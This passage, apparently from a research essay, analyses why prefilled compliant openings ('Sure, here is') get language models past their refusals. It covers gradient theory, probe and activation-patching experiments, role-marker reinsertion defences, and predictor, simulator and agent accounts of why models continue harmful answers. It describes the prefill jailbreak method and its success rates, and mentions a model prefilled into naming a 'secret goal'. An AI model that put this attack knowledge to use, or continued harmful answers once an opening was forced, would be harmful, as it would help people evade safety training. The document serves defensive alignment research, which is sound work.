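Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a gradient analysis based on harm instead of predictability. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. The contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is then the average of

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

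If the choice of token at that position doesn't affect the expected harm, this covariance is zero. A token can be quite unpredictable and still provide no training signal about safety, for example when the only choice left is how to word a refusal. The argument of Lyu and colleagues lacked this step.

Young then assumes that the first $k$ tokens determine how harmful the reply will be, and calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. Every position after it has a gradient of zero. Young therefore concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective, and that better optimisation or more data would not make it deeper.

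Whether that conclusion holds depends on why the opening determines the outcome. If the scoring gives no credit for a late refusal, it holds, because training has nothing to gain from recovery. But the scoring may give credit for a late refusal, while the model almost never produces one. A language model gives every possible continuation at least a little probability, so the later gradients would be small but not zero. Training would then stall at shallow alignment even though a better solution exists.

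Young also recognizes that all positions share the same parameters, so changes meant for the opening can accidentally alter later tokens. Young predicts that these changes are unrelated to harm and leave the chance of recovery near the base model's. Bach and colleagues' result is some evidence against this, because magnifying a difference unrelated to harm should not have made the answers safer. But they tested only four supplied tokens, which may fall short of the horizon.

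### What ideal training would produce

It is possible to work out exactly what reinforcement learning would produce if it succeeded completely. The standard objective, as given in *Mission Impossible* (2024), a statistical analysis of attacks on language models, combines a reward $r(x,y)$ with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning:

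$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same solution.

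The same rule holds after any opening $\hat{y}$ that the starting model could produce, however unlikely. If $z$ is the rest of the reply, then

$$\pi^*(z \mid x, \hat{y}) \propto \pi_0(z \mid x, \hat{y})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, \hat{y}z)}{\beta}\right)$$

The probability of the opening itself cancels out. Suppose that after some harmful opening the starting model's odds of turning back are 1 to 1,000, and that every reply that turns back earns the same amount more than every reply that carries on. The ideal odds are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the extra reward:

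| Extra reward for turning back | Ideal odds of turning back | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| $5\beta$ | 0.15 to 1 | 13% |
| $7\beta$ | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| $10\beta$ | 22 to 1 | 96% |

An advantage of $10\beta$ would turn a model that almost never recovered into one that nearly always did. Young derives the same kind of shift for an objective with an explicit bonus for recovery, and notes that the bonus required grows with the logarithm of how rare recovery was. If the starting odds were one to a million, reaching even odds would take a bonus of almost $14\beta$.

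Actual training can come very close to the maximum without learning any of this. The shortfall is $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and the part due to behaviour after one opening is weighted by how often the trained model produces that opening. If the model keeps its odds of 1 to 1,000 where the ideal is 22 to 1, the divergence at that point is about 3.1. When the opening has a probability of one in a million, correcting this would raise the objective by only about three millionths of $\beta$.

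All this assumes that the reward favours a late refusal over a completed harmful answer, and there is some reason to doubt that. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) cut the replies in a large preference dataset to 40% of their length and trained a reward model on them. It outperformed one trained on the full replies. Much of what distinguishes a preferred reply apparently comes early, and a reward model that relies on the opening might score "Sure, here is" badly whatever follows. But the dataset covered preferences in general, and such datasets probably contain few replies that change direction partway, so a reward model's accuracy on them is weak evidence of how it would score a late refusal.

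Switching to a refusal should also help less as more of the harmful answer appears, because the dangerous part may already have been written. An ideal model might switch reliably after five tokens but seldom after two hundred.

A failure to recover early in a reply therefore points to one of two faults in training. Either the reward for recovering was high enough but training sampled too few harmful openings for the model to learn from it, or the reward for recovering was too low. Developers could find out which by having their reward model score pairs of replies with the same harmful opening, one that then refuses and one that continues with the harmful content.

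## What happens inside a model that continues a harmful opening?

A model that continues a harmful opening may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still represent the harm and continue anyway. The answer would look the same in both cases, and the gaps in training described above could produce either one. Researchers have to examine what the model computes before producing its next token to tell the two apart.

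### How researchers look inside

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. It learns one weight for each number in the hidden state $h$, plus a constant $b$, and computes

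$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $p$ is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. If the probe works on requests outside its training set, the hidden state contains information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The model may still make no use of that information.

Activation patching tests how a hidden state affects a model's output. Researchers change the state while the model is running, for example by swapping in a hidden state from another run or by adding a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers that raises the harm score. Any large change can disturb a model, so the experiment needs a control that makes an equally large change with unrelated content.

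In this section, a model "registers" harm if its hidden states carry the information that the text is harmful and that information has some influence on what it writes. Registering harm in this weak sense doesn't imply that the model could report that someone else wrote its opening.

### Does the model register that the request is harmful?

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) applied both methods to small open-weight models. Kwon trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each request, using harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary harmless instructions. The attack started each reply with a short affirmative phrase.

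| Model | Refusals without the opening | Refusals with the opening | Mean harm score, harmful requests answered | Mean harm score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The models answered requests that the probe scored as clearly harmful, between 0.91 and 0.98. But part of this result is guaranteed, as Kwon points out. The opening comes after the request, and later tokens can't affect earlier hidden states, so the harm score is the same with and without the opening. The probe would have given the same scores even if the opening had removed all signs of harm from the hidden states of the tokens that followed.

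The scores show that the signal was strong to begin with, so a failure to detect that these requests were harmful can't explain the compliance. They also mean that prefilling can't defeat a filter that reads the hidden state at the end of the request, though attacks that change the request itself still might.

The full attack succeeded on almost every request, so Kwon could not tell whether a stronger harm signal made refusal more likely. Kwon therefore tried a less committal opening on 70 harmful requests, and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 and answered 29. Across all pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. With so few requests this is only moderate evidence, but it suggests that the harm signal still influences the outcome when the opening is less committal.

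The probe is not a general detector of harm. Kwon also tested it on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. These scored 0.21 on average, so the probe wasn't just picking up alarming words. But the benchmark's unsafe requests scored only 0.49, because the probe had learned the phrasing of AdvBench. This weakness affects the main comparison less, since that comparison uses only AdvBench.

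### Restoring the harm signal

In the first patching experiment, Kwon replaced the hidden state at the start of the reply with an average taken from either harmful or harmless requests. Both averages returned refusal to about 100%, because any large enough disturbance broke the influence of the opening.

Adding only the harm direction throughout the reply raised refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B from at most 7% to 48%. Random directions of the same size raised it to 14% on average, with individual results from 0% to 60%. On requests not used to find the direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. The harm signal therefore has some influence of its own, but part of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model's activations.

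Kwon then varied where in the reply to restore the signal, using a stretch of 22 tokens made up of the opening and the 18 tokens that the model wrote next:

| Where Kwon restored the harm signal | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

Kwon concludes that the attack works through an early window of the reply. However, the first half of the reply contains the opening and the second half doesn't. When a follow-up test restored the signal only on tokens the model had written, the model refused at most 3% of requests. It refused 10% when the signal was restored on the opening and the first written token, and 50% when the signal was restored over the first third of the reply. For the model to refuse often, the signal had to be present on the opening and continue for several tokens afterwards.

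The "first half" is also only about eleven tokens long, so this experiment doesn't show what it would take to bring back a refusal after a hundred tokens.

A broader intervention worked better. Kwon recorded the average difference between the model's hidden states when it was refusing and when it was complying, then added it to the hidden states early in the attacked replies. Refusal rose to 74% on new requests, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. This shows that the model can still be pushed back into refusing after the opening. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the model was already writing a refusal when Kwon recorded the refusal states, so the difference reflects the words of a refusal as well as whatever caused it.

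Kwon found no single part of the model that controls refusal. Disabling any one of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, did not stop any of its refusals. The computation behind refusal seems to be spread widely through the model, even though a few words at the start of a reply can prevent a refusal.

### Does the opening suppress refusal?

Each new token gets information from earlier ones through attention. Kwon blocked attention to the opening for the first few tokens the model wrote. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. When Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other tokens, the model refused 1% of the time and 50% of replies had harmful content. Blocking attention to the opening only for later tokens made almost no difference.

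This could happen because the opening suppresses a mechanism that safety training built, or because the model is just continuing a text, as any language model would. A base model has no such mechanism to suppress, so Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the same model. Blocking attention to the opening cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while the control left them at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the rate fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control.

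Kwon concludes that the opening influences the model mostly through ordinary text continuation, much like the consistency that Lyu and colleagues describe. When that influence weakens, the safety-trained model goes back to refusing, while the base model's text gets worse. This doesn't clearly support the predictor account, because an agent built from a transformer would also have to use attention to access its earlier words.

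The control shows that a model can depend on the opening in this way without any safety training, but Kwon found a small additional effect in the safety-trained model. Blocking attention to the opening makes the compliant continuation less likely. In the safety-trained model, 24% of the lost probability went to words that begin refusals, compared with 3% in the base model. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the continuation lost only 5.6 percentage points in the safety-trained model and 17 in the base model, so refusal words gained about 1.3 and 0.5 points respectively. Kwon can't say whether the gain comes from a suppressed refusal returning or from a learned tendency to fall back on refusing.

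These results come from one independent researcher, and most of them are from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon ran the full set of patching experiments on only two models. Kwon identified refusals with a fixed list of phrases, but a separate automatic measure of harmful content consistently moved in the opposite direction from the refusal rate, so the phrase list probably didn't create the main effects.

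I am less confident that the results carry over to larger models. In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful opening reduced refusals only from 98% to 24%. Blocking attention to the opening removed the harmful content, but the refusal rate was still just 20%, so weakening the opening's influence doesn't always produce a refusal.

### How the refusal signal fades

Kwon's probe stops at the end of the request. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) followed the model's internal signals through the opening, where the result isn't fixed in advance, in *J-Anchor*. They used the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words a hidden state makes more likely later in the text. Their harm signal was a direction associated with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", and their refusal signal was one associated with words such as "sorry" and "cannot". They set each signal's zero point at its average for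 harmless requests.

Both signals weakened as the opening went on, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the opening, when the model began to write, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal was still detectable. As the model wrote its answer, the refusal signal recovered more strongly when the attack failed than when it succeeded.

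Yang and colleagues then tried to keep the refusal signal up. They set a target using both signals, measured at the assistant role marker just before the opening, and raised the refusal signal whenever it dropped below that target. The table shows attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Model | No intervention | Random directions | Refusal signal raised |
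|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 80.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7% | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 53.0% | 11.5% |

On three of the models, the refusal directions worked much better than random ones. On Gemma 4, random directions worked almost as well, so the effect there may be another case of general disturbance.

Yang and colleagues are generous in calling this restoration. They set the target at two or three times the higher of the harm and refusal signals at the role marker, so the intervention could push refusal well above its starting level. The directions are also defined by the words of a refusal, so pushing a model along them makes those words more likely whether or not the model has detected any harm.

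The intervention, however, switched on only when the signals at the role marker suggested a risky request. Llama-3.1-8B refused 7.6% of the harmless XSTest requests with or without it, while Gemma 4's refusals rose from 12% to 16%. The models' hidden states before the opening were enough to distinguish most of the requests that needed a refusal from those that didn't.

### Putting the role marker back

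Another way to bring back refusal is to repeat the text that normally comes just before it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives some reason to expect this to work. It found that hidden states at the end of a request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the template tokens after the request, which lead into the assistant's turn, grouped by whether the model refused. Removing those template tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B. The requests were the same, so some of the tendency to refuse depends on the template.

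Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, repeated the assistant role marker partway through a harmful reply. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write long harmful answers, then used up to 2,500 tokens of these as openings. They tested models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They used a keyword rule to identify refusals in the next few dozen tokens.

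For Gemma-2-9B, with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the refusal rates were:

| Set of harmful requests | Continuing as usual | After a new role marker |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 90.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 93.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% as the openings got longer. With the intervention, it was at least 90% at every length up to 2,500 tokens. The researchers could not insert the marker directly into Claude's input, so they added an extra assistant message containing a single word and relied on Anthropic's software to supply the marker. They could not see the string the model received, so it is less certain that a new marker caused the change.

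The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. We would expect this if the marker brings back refusals that training has already made likely to follow it.

Yang and colleagues independently tested the method on newer models, again with 500-token openings. On StrongREJECT, it cut attack success from 90.4% to 6.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 91.7% to zero for Qwen3.5-4B, and from 90.7% to 14.7% for Qwen3-8B. However, it also increased refusals of harmless requests. When they inserted the marker every 25 tokens as a routine check, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on XSTest rose from 7.6% to 40.8% according to one judge, but only from 6.8% to 11.6% according to another. Each check gives the model another chance to refuse, so some of these refusals may depend little on what it has written.

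Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states at the inserted marker. These probes distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy and consistently outperformed probes on the last token of the reply. The harmful training examples all came from one fine-tuned GPT model while the harmless ones came from elsewhere, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise the source. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probes also detected most of the harmful replies that models wrote themselves under other kinds of attack.

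In one example from Gemma-2, the researchers tracked several internal features associated with refusal. These features were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became strongly active at the new marker. One example is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the decline that Yang and colleagues measured.

Inserting a marker doesn't change the model's parameters, and the harmful text stays in its context. If the model refuses after the marker, it must have been able to refuse all along, and something about being in the middle of a reply kept it from doing so. It is therefore unlikely that models continue harmful openings because they can't recognise the harm or no longer know how to refuse.

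A new role marker ends the harmful passage and begins another turn. The model then treats the passage as an earlier message and refuses at the start of its reply, where refusals appear in its training examples. Stopping partway through its own answer is a different task, and Gemma-2-9B almost never stopped after 500 harmful tokens.

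## What do the predictor, simulator and agent accounts expect?

A supporter of the predictor, simulator or agent account could explain almost any result of a prefill experiment after seeing it. So the experiment tests an account only if we know in advance how the account implies a model will continue a reply that already begins with compliance, and which results would count against the account.

### Predictors

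*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model's function as predicting how a text would continue if it came from the public internet. This fits base models almost by definition. The predictor account is the stronger claim that a finished chat model is still best understood as a text predictor, though the text it predicts has changed.

To predict text well, a model often has to guess at things the text leaves out, such as who is writing and what that person wants. If $\theta$ stands for these unstated facts, an ideal predictor averages over the possibilities:

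$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x, y_{1:k}) = \sum_{\theta} P(y_{k+1} \mid \theta, x, y_{1:k})\, P(\theta \mid x, y_{1:k})$$

The last factor is the predictor's belief about $\theta$ given the request and the first $k$ tokens of the reply. Every token can change that belief, including the tokens of a prefill. A real network only has to produce roughly the probabilities that this sum would give, and it can do so without computing the sum.

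After safety training, a model no longer predicts ordinary internet text, so a supporter of the predictor account has to say what it predicts instead. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, discusses one answer, that fine-tuning works roughly like giving the model evidence. The base model implicitly holds many hypotheses about where a piece of text comes from. Training on a reply $y$ to a request $x$ shifts weight to the hypotheses that predicted $y$ from those that predicted something else. The chat model then predicts text as before, but with the new weights. Marks and colleagues think this view is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

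A predictor should continue a compliant opening with whatever usually follows such openings in the text it learned to predict. If a model reliably went back to refusing, that would count against the predictor account only if answers in that text seldom switch from complying to refusing, so the account rules out very little until we know what the training data contained.

### Simulators

The simulator account is a more specific version of the predictor account. On this view, a model predicts text largely by inferring which character is speaking and what that character would say next.

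Shanahan and colleagues compare a chat system to a performer in improvised theatre. The system starts from a short description of a helpful assistant, and the conversation then extends or overwrites that description, so a user can lead the system into quite a different role. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it. A language model with nowhere to write an object down doesn't pick one, but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that still fit. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the model treats characters the same way, keeping a range of them that fit the text so far and never settling on one.

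Shanahan and colleagues deny that a chat system reveals what it is really like when users get it to threaten or abuse them. They accept that such cases show the model can produce unpleasant characters, as we would expect from the text it learned from. But they argue that the model has no agenda or authentic voice behind its characters, and conclude that "it is role-play all the way down". By this reasoning, a harmful answer after a prefill reveals no more about the model's true nature than a refusal does.

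Their paper is about base models, before any reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to safety-trained models. *The Persona Selection Model* describes pre-training as teaching the model a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Further training favours the versions that would have given the replies in the training examples. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it again. Some attacks fill the prompt with earlier cases of compliance. Marks and colleagues think these work by giving the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

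Marks and colleagues explain compliant openings in the same way. Once a reply begins compliantly, they write, "the LLM will impute that the Assistant is most likely complying", and it continues accordingly. One of their examples involves no harmful request. Someone asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and prefilled the start of its reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, a stock goal for AI systems in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. More likely, the opening implied an AI with a secret goal, and the model supplied the most familiar one.

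The simulator account implies at least one prediction that the bare predictor account doesn't. It holds that a character's traits come as a set, so an opening that changes which character is speaking should also change things unrelated to the request, such as how honest the model is later in the conversation. Marks and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why models trained on insecure code sometimes express a wish to harm people. If prefilled models gave harmful answers but otherwise behaved exactly like the usual Assistant, that would count against a simple version of the simulator account.

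Such a result wouldn't refute the persona selection model, though. The opening might show only that the Assistant is willing to help with this one request. Marks and colleagues also don't claim that a language model always stays in character, that it simulates the Assistant perfectly, or that the Assistant's traits explain everything the model does. These qualifications are sensible, but they make it hard to say in advance which result would prove the account wrong.

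### How much should an opening change the prediction?

We can work out what a predictor should infer from a prefill in a simple invented case. Suppose the speaker in the assistant's turn is one of two characters. One refuses harmful requests and has a prior probability of 0.99. The other complies and has a prior probability of 0.01. The refusing character would begin with a certain compliant opening only once in ten thousand replies, and the complying character would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the speaker is the complying character, given the opening, is

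$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.98$$

A few opening words raise the probability of the complying character from 1% to about 98%, because that character is 5,000 times as likely as the refusing one to begin a reply with them.

This assumes that the speaker wrote the opening. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that someone else fixed the first words of the reply, and that such a person would choose this opening half the time, whichever character is speaking. The opening's total probability is still 0.5 for the complying character. For the refusing one, it rises from 0.0001 to

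$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0251$$

and the probability of the complying character becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.0251} \approx 0.17$$

The most likely explanation is now that someone inserted the opening, with a probability of about 84%. An inserted opening is no evidence about the speaker, so in that case the complying character stays at 1%. The result depends heavily on how common the predictor takes tampering to be:

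| Chance that someone else wrote the opening | Probability of the complying character |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 0.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

A pure predictor that expects tampering can therefore recover from a prefill without having any goals. A predictor could also recover because it starts out very confident about who is speaking. If the complying character had a prior probability of one in a million, the opening would raise that probability to only 0.5%, even if tampering were impossible.

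In both cases, the prediction also depends on what the predictor has learned about how a refusing character continues after a compliant opening. If such characters nearly always break off in its training text, it will predict a refusal. If the training text contains no examples, inferring that the speaker would normally refuse may not make a refusal much more likely, because the next few words still have to follow from "Sure, here is".

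Ordinary documents rarely contain words that someone else inserted into the author's sentence without marking the change. A predictor trained mainly on such documents should give tampering a very low probability, which puts it near the top of the table.

### Agents

Marks and colleagues define agency roughly as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They describe several places where a chat model's agency might lie. At one extreme, often called the "shoggoth" view after a monster from horror fiction, the network itself is an agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. At the other extreme, the network is more like an operating system, and only the characters it simulates have goals. Between the two, the network might learn a simple way of switching characters that serves a goal none of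 the characters has. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might change personality whenever the user seemed bored.

According to the agent account, the safety-trained model itself has goals. If only a simulated Assistant had them, a prefilled opening could lead the model to simulate someone else, and the Assistant's goals would no longer affect the reply.

Suppose a model is an agent with an aversion to giving harmful help, and it is partway through a harmful answer. It can't take back what it has written, but it can compare the consequences of continuing and stopping. Stopping prevents whatever harm the rest of the answer would do, and its only drawback is an abrupt change of direction. Such an agent should usually stop, most reliably before the dangerous details appear. It has no reason to continue just because a continuation is the most likely text.

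This prediction assumes that the agent recognises the harm, which the probe experiments suggest models often do. It also assumes that the agent can change direction, doesn't take the opening as a sign that the request is acceptable, and has the aversion in the first place. An agent that refused during training only because refusals earned reward might be willing to carry on. If a model doesn't recover, a supporter of the agent account has to give up at least one of these assumptions but can still claim that the model is an agent.

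### How their behaviour should differ

Hubinger's *Agents vs predictors concrete differentiating factors* looks for tests that could distinguish an agent from a predictor that only imitates one. One test, which he credits to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez, fills a prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent should still behave well, whatever it did before, while a predictor should infer that it is probably predicting a bad agent and continue to behave badly. A harmful prefill is a small version of this test, with one fabricated example instead of many.

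As the worked example shows, however, a predictor can pass if it suspects tampering or is sure enough of the speaker. A more direct test of the difference between predictors and agents, also from Hubinger, is to give the model reliable information about how systems of its kind usually behave. With prefilling, this could mean telling a model that most assistants that begin a harmful answer go on to finish it. A predictor should then become more likely to finish the answer, while an agent that wants to avoid the harm has little reason to change.

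Hubinger points out two difficulties with this kind of test. An agent trying to be helpful would still change its behavior somewhat, because what other helpful systems do is evidence about what is helpful. And no model will respond to information it doesn't believe. Hubinger therefore expects the test to show which models are more like predictors than others, but not whether any one model is a predictor.

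Repeated sampling might also help distinguish a predictor from an agent, because a predictor averages over the possible speakers, whereas an agent is one of them. Hubinger imagines a trap that only 1% of deceptive AI systems would fall for. A deceptive agent would most likely be among the other 99% and show no change in behaviour. A predictor of deceptive systems should nearly always show a small change, because the 1% are part of what it predicts. Similarly, if each character acts as expected, the predictor in the worked example should comply in about 17% of replies to the same prefilled request, while an agent with a settled aversion should refuse nearly every time. But a mixture of answers wouldn't prove that the model is a predictor, since an agent's choices could also vary between samples.

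An experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purest form of the predictor account. A user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred and one that it strongly disliked, and the model had to continue that message instead of replying to it. When heads meant the preferred task, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. It showed the same bias towards the preferred task across 50 versions of the experiment, half of them with heads and tails swapped, while its base model usually stayed near even odds. A pure predictor of what users write should have no reason to favour the Assistant's preferred task.

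The second result resembles a prefill. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no chat format around it, the model always changed the subject. Most documents that begin this way would presumably continue the list. But supporters of the other views can explain both results by suggesting that the model itself may have acquired the preferences, or that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations help much in deciding between those explanations.

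### Conditioning and intervention

Predictors and agents should also differ in what they infer from their own past outputs. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and that the prize was always inside, but not that the expert already knew where it was.

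The model can use this pattern to predict the expert correctly. When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in whichever box it picked, even though its chance of winning is one half.

The mistake is to condition on the choice as if it carried the expert's knowledge. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $a$ is the choice, conditioning gives

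$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which leaves the belief about $\theta$ as it was:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the expert's knowledge caused it. No such knowledge caused the model's choice, so the model makes an error if it treats that choice as evidence too. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

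A longer test used five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. Each method was run three times for twenty rounds. When the model conditioned on its own past choices, it tended to repeat them, and in two runs it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated those choices as interventions, it tried more machines and ended up mostly choosing the best one in all three runs.

The same distinction applies to a model that reads its own reply. If $\theta$ is now the character who is speaking and $\hat{y}$ is the opening, the two methods give

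$$P(\theta \mid x, \hat{y}) \propto P(\hat{y} \mid \theta, x)\, P(\theta \mid x), \qquad P(\theta \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\hat{y})) = P(\theta \mid x)$$

In the worked example, the factor that the second formula leaves out is 0.0001 for the refusing character and 0.5 for the complying one. Without that factor, the probability of the complying character stays at 1%.

An agent has good reason to use the second formula for words it wrote itself. It had read only the request when it chose them, so it can't learn anything about the request from that choice that it couldn't have known already. This would not hold if the choice drew on something no longer in the context, such as deleted reasoning.

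Learning to predict recorded text doesn't teach a model to make this distinction, because the earlier words in a document are evidence about its author. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts first and an expert then shows what they would have done in the same situation. Recordings aren't enough for this because they don't show how the expert would have responded to the model's actions.

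The difference also affects when a model should recover. In the earlier case with a 5% chance of tampering, the complying character has a probability of 17%. Suppose that character always writes another harmful sentence, and the refusing one does so 1% of the time. If the first new sentence is harmful and the model conditions on it, the complying character's probability rises to about 95%, and the model will probably never refuse. About 17% of replies are still harmful after three sentences. If the model instead treats each sentence as an intervention, the probability stays at 17%, so the model has another good chance to refuse at every new sentence. After three sentences, about 0.5% of replies are still harmful.

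A model that conditions on its own words should usually recover almost at once or not at all, while one that treats them as actions should have roughly the same chance of recovering at every sentence. A steady rate of recovery throughout a reply would therefore be some evidence of the second kind of model. However, a predictor could show the same pattern if its training data contained replies that recovered at many points.

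All this assumes that the hidden fact is settled before the action. Ortega and colleagues note that if the choice of box came first and determined where the prize went, the choice would be good evidence of the prize's location. This matters for the simulator account because in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions, there is no object until the answers determine one. If a character is likewise undetermined until the text settles it, a model that continues a compliant opening isn't mistaken about who is speaking. It would be mistaken only if safety training had already settled the Assistant's character, a view closer to the persona selection model.

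### Neither an action nor an ordinary observation

A prefill doesn't fit easily into this scheme. The model didn't write it, so it isn't one of the model's actions. Ortega and colleagues discuss a case where a person supplies the first and third words of a text and the model writes the second. They treat the supplied words as observations, which the model should condition on because they carry information about the person who chose them.

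A prefill carries information about the user. An opening brace suggests that the user wants JSON, and a compliant opening after a harmful request suggests that the user expects a refusal and wants to avoid it. Neither is evidence about the Assistant's character, but the chat template labels the prefill as the model's own words.

In the worked example, the right belief about the speaker depends on how the model classifies the opening:

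| How the model treats the opening | Probability of the complying character |
|---|---|
| As the speaker's words, with no chance of tampering | 98% |
| As the speaker's words, with a 5% chance of tampering | 17% |
| As the model's own action | 1% |
| As words that someone else certainly inserted | 1% |

The last two give the same figure, but only a model that detects that the words were inserted can also use the insertion as evidence about the user. It might reasonably rate the request as more suspicious than it did before the prefill.

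Ortega and colleagues say that a token and its intervened version are best seen as entirely different symbols, but a language model normally gets the same symbol for both. They compare the problem to one the brain seems to have solved. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, so we don't mistake our own movements for something happening to us. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. A chat model gets no such copy when it writes a token, so to disown an opening, it would first have to work out from the text that someone else had written it.

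## Do models notice that an opening was not their own?

When researchers ask, some models can sometimes tell that someone else wrote part of their reply. Whether they notice without being asked, and whether noticing changes what they write, are separate questions.

Researchers measure both prefill detection and prefill resistance. A model detects a prefill when it correctly reports that someone else wrote part of its earlier output. It resists a prefill when it returns to its usual answer, whether or not it reports the prefill. For example, a model that normally prefers tea might drift back to tea after an opening that praises coffee, without mentioning the opening. Or it might recommend coffee and then, when asked, correctly say that it didn't write the opening.

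### Why the main test used harmless questions

A model that breaks off a harmful answer may have noticed that the words weren't its own, or the harmful content may have triggered a refusal. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by asking about everyday choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They also left out politics, where a model could disown an opinion just by considering what an assistant like itself is supposed to say.

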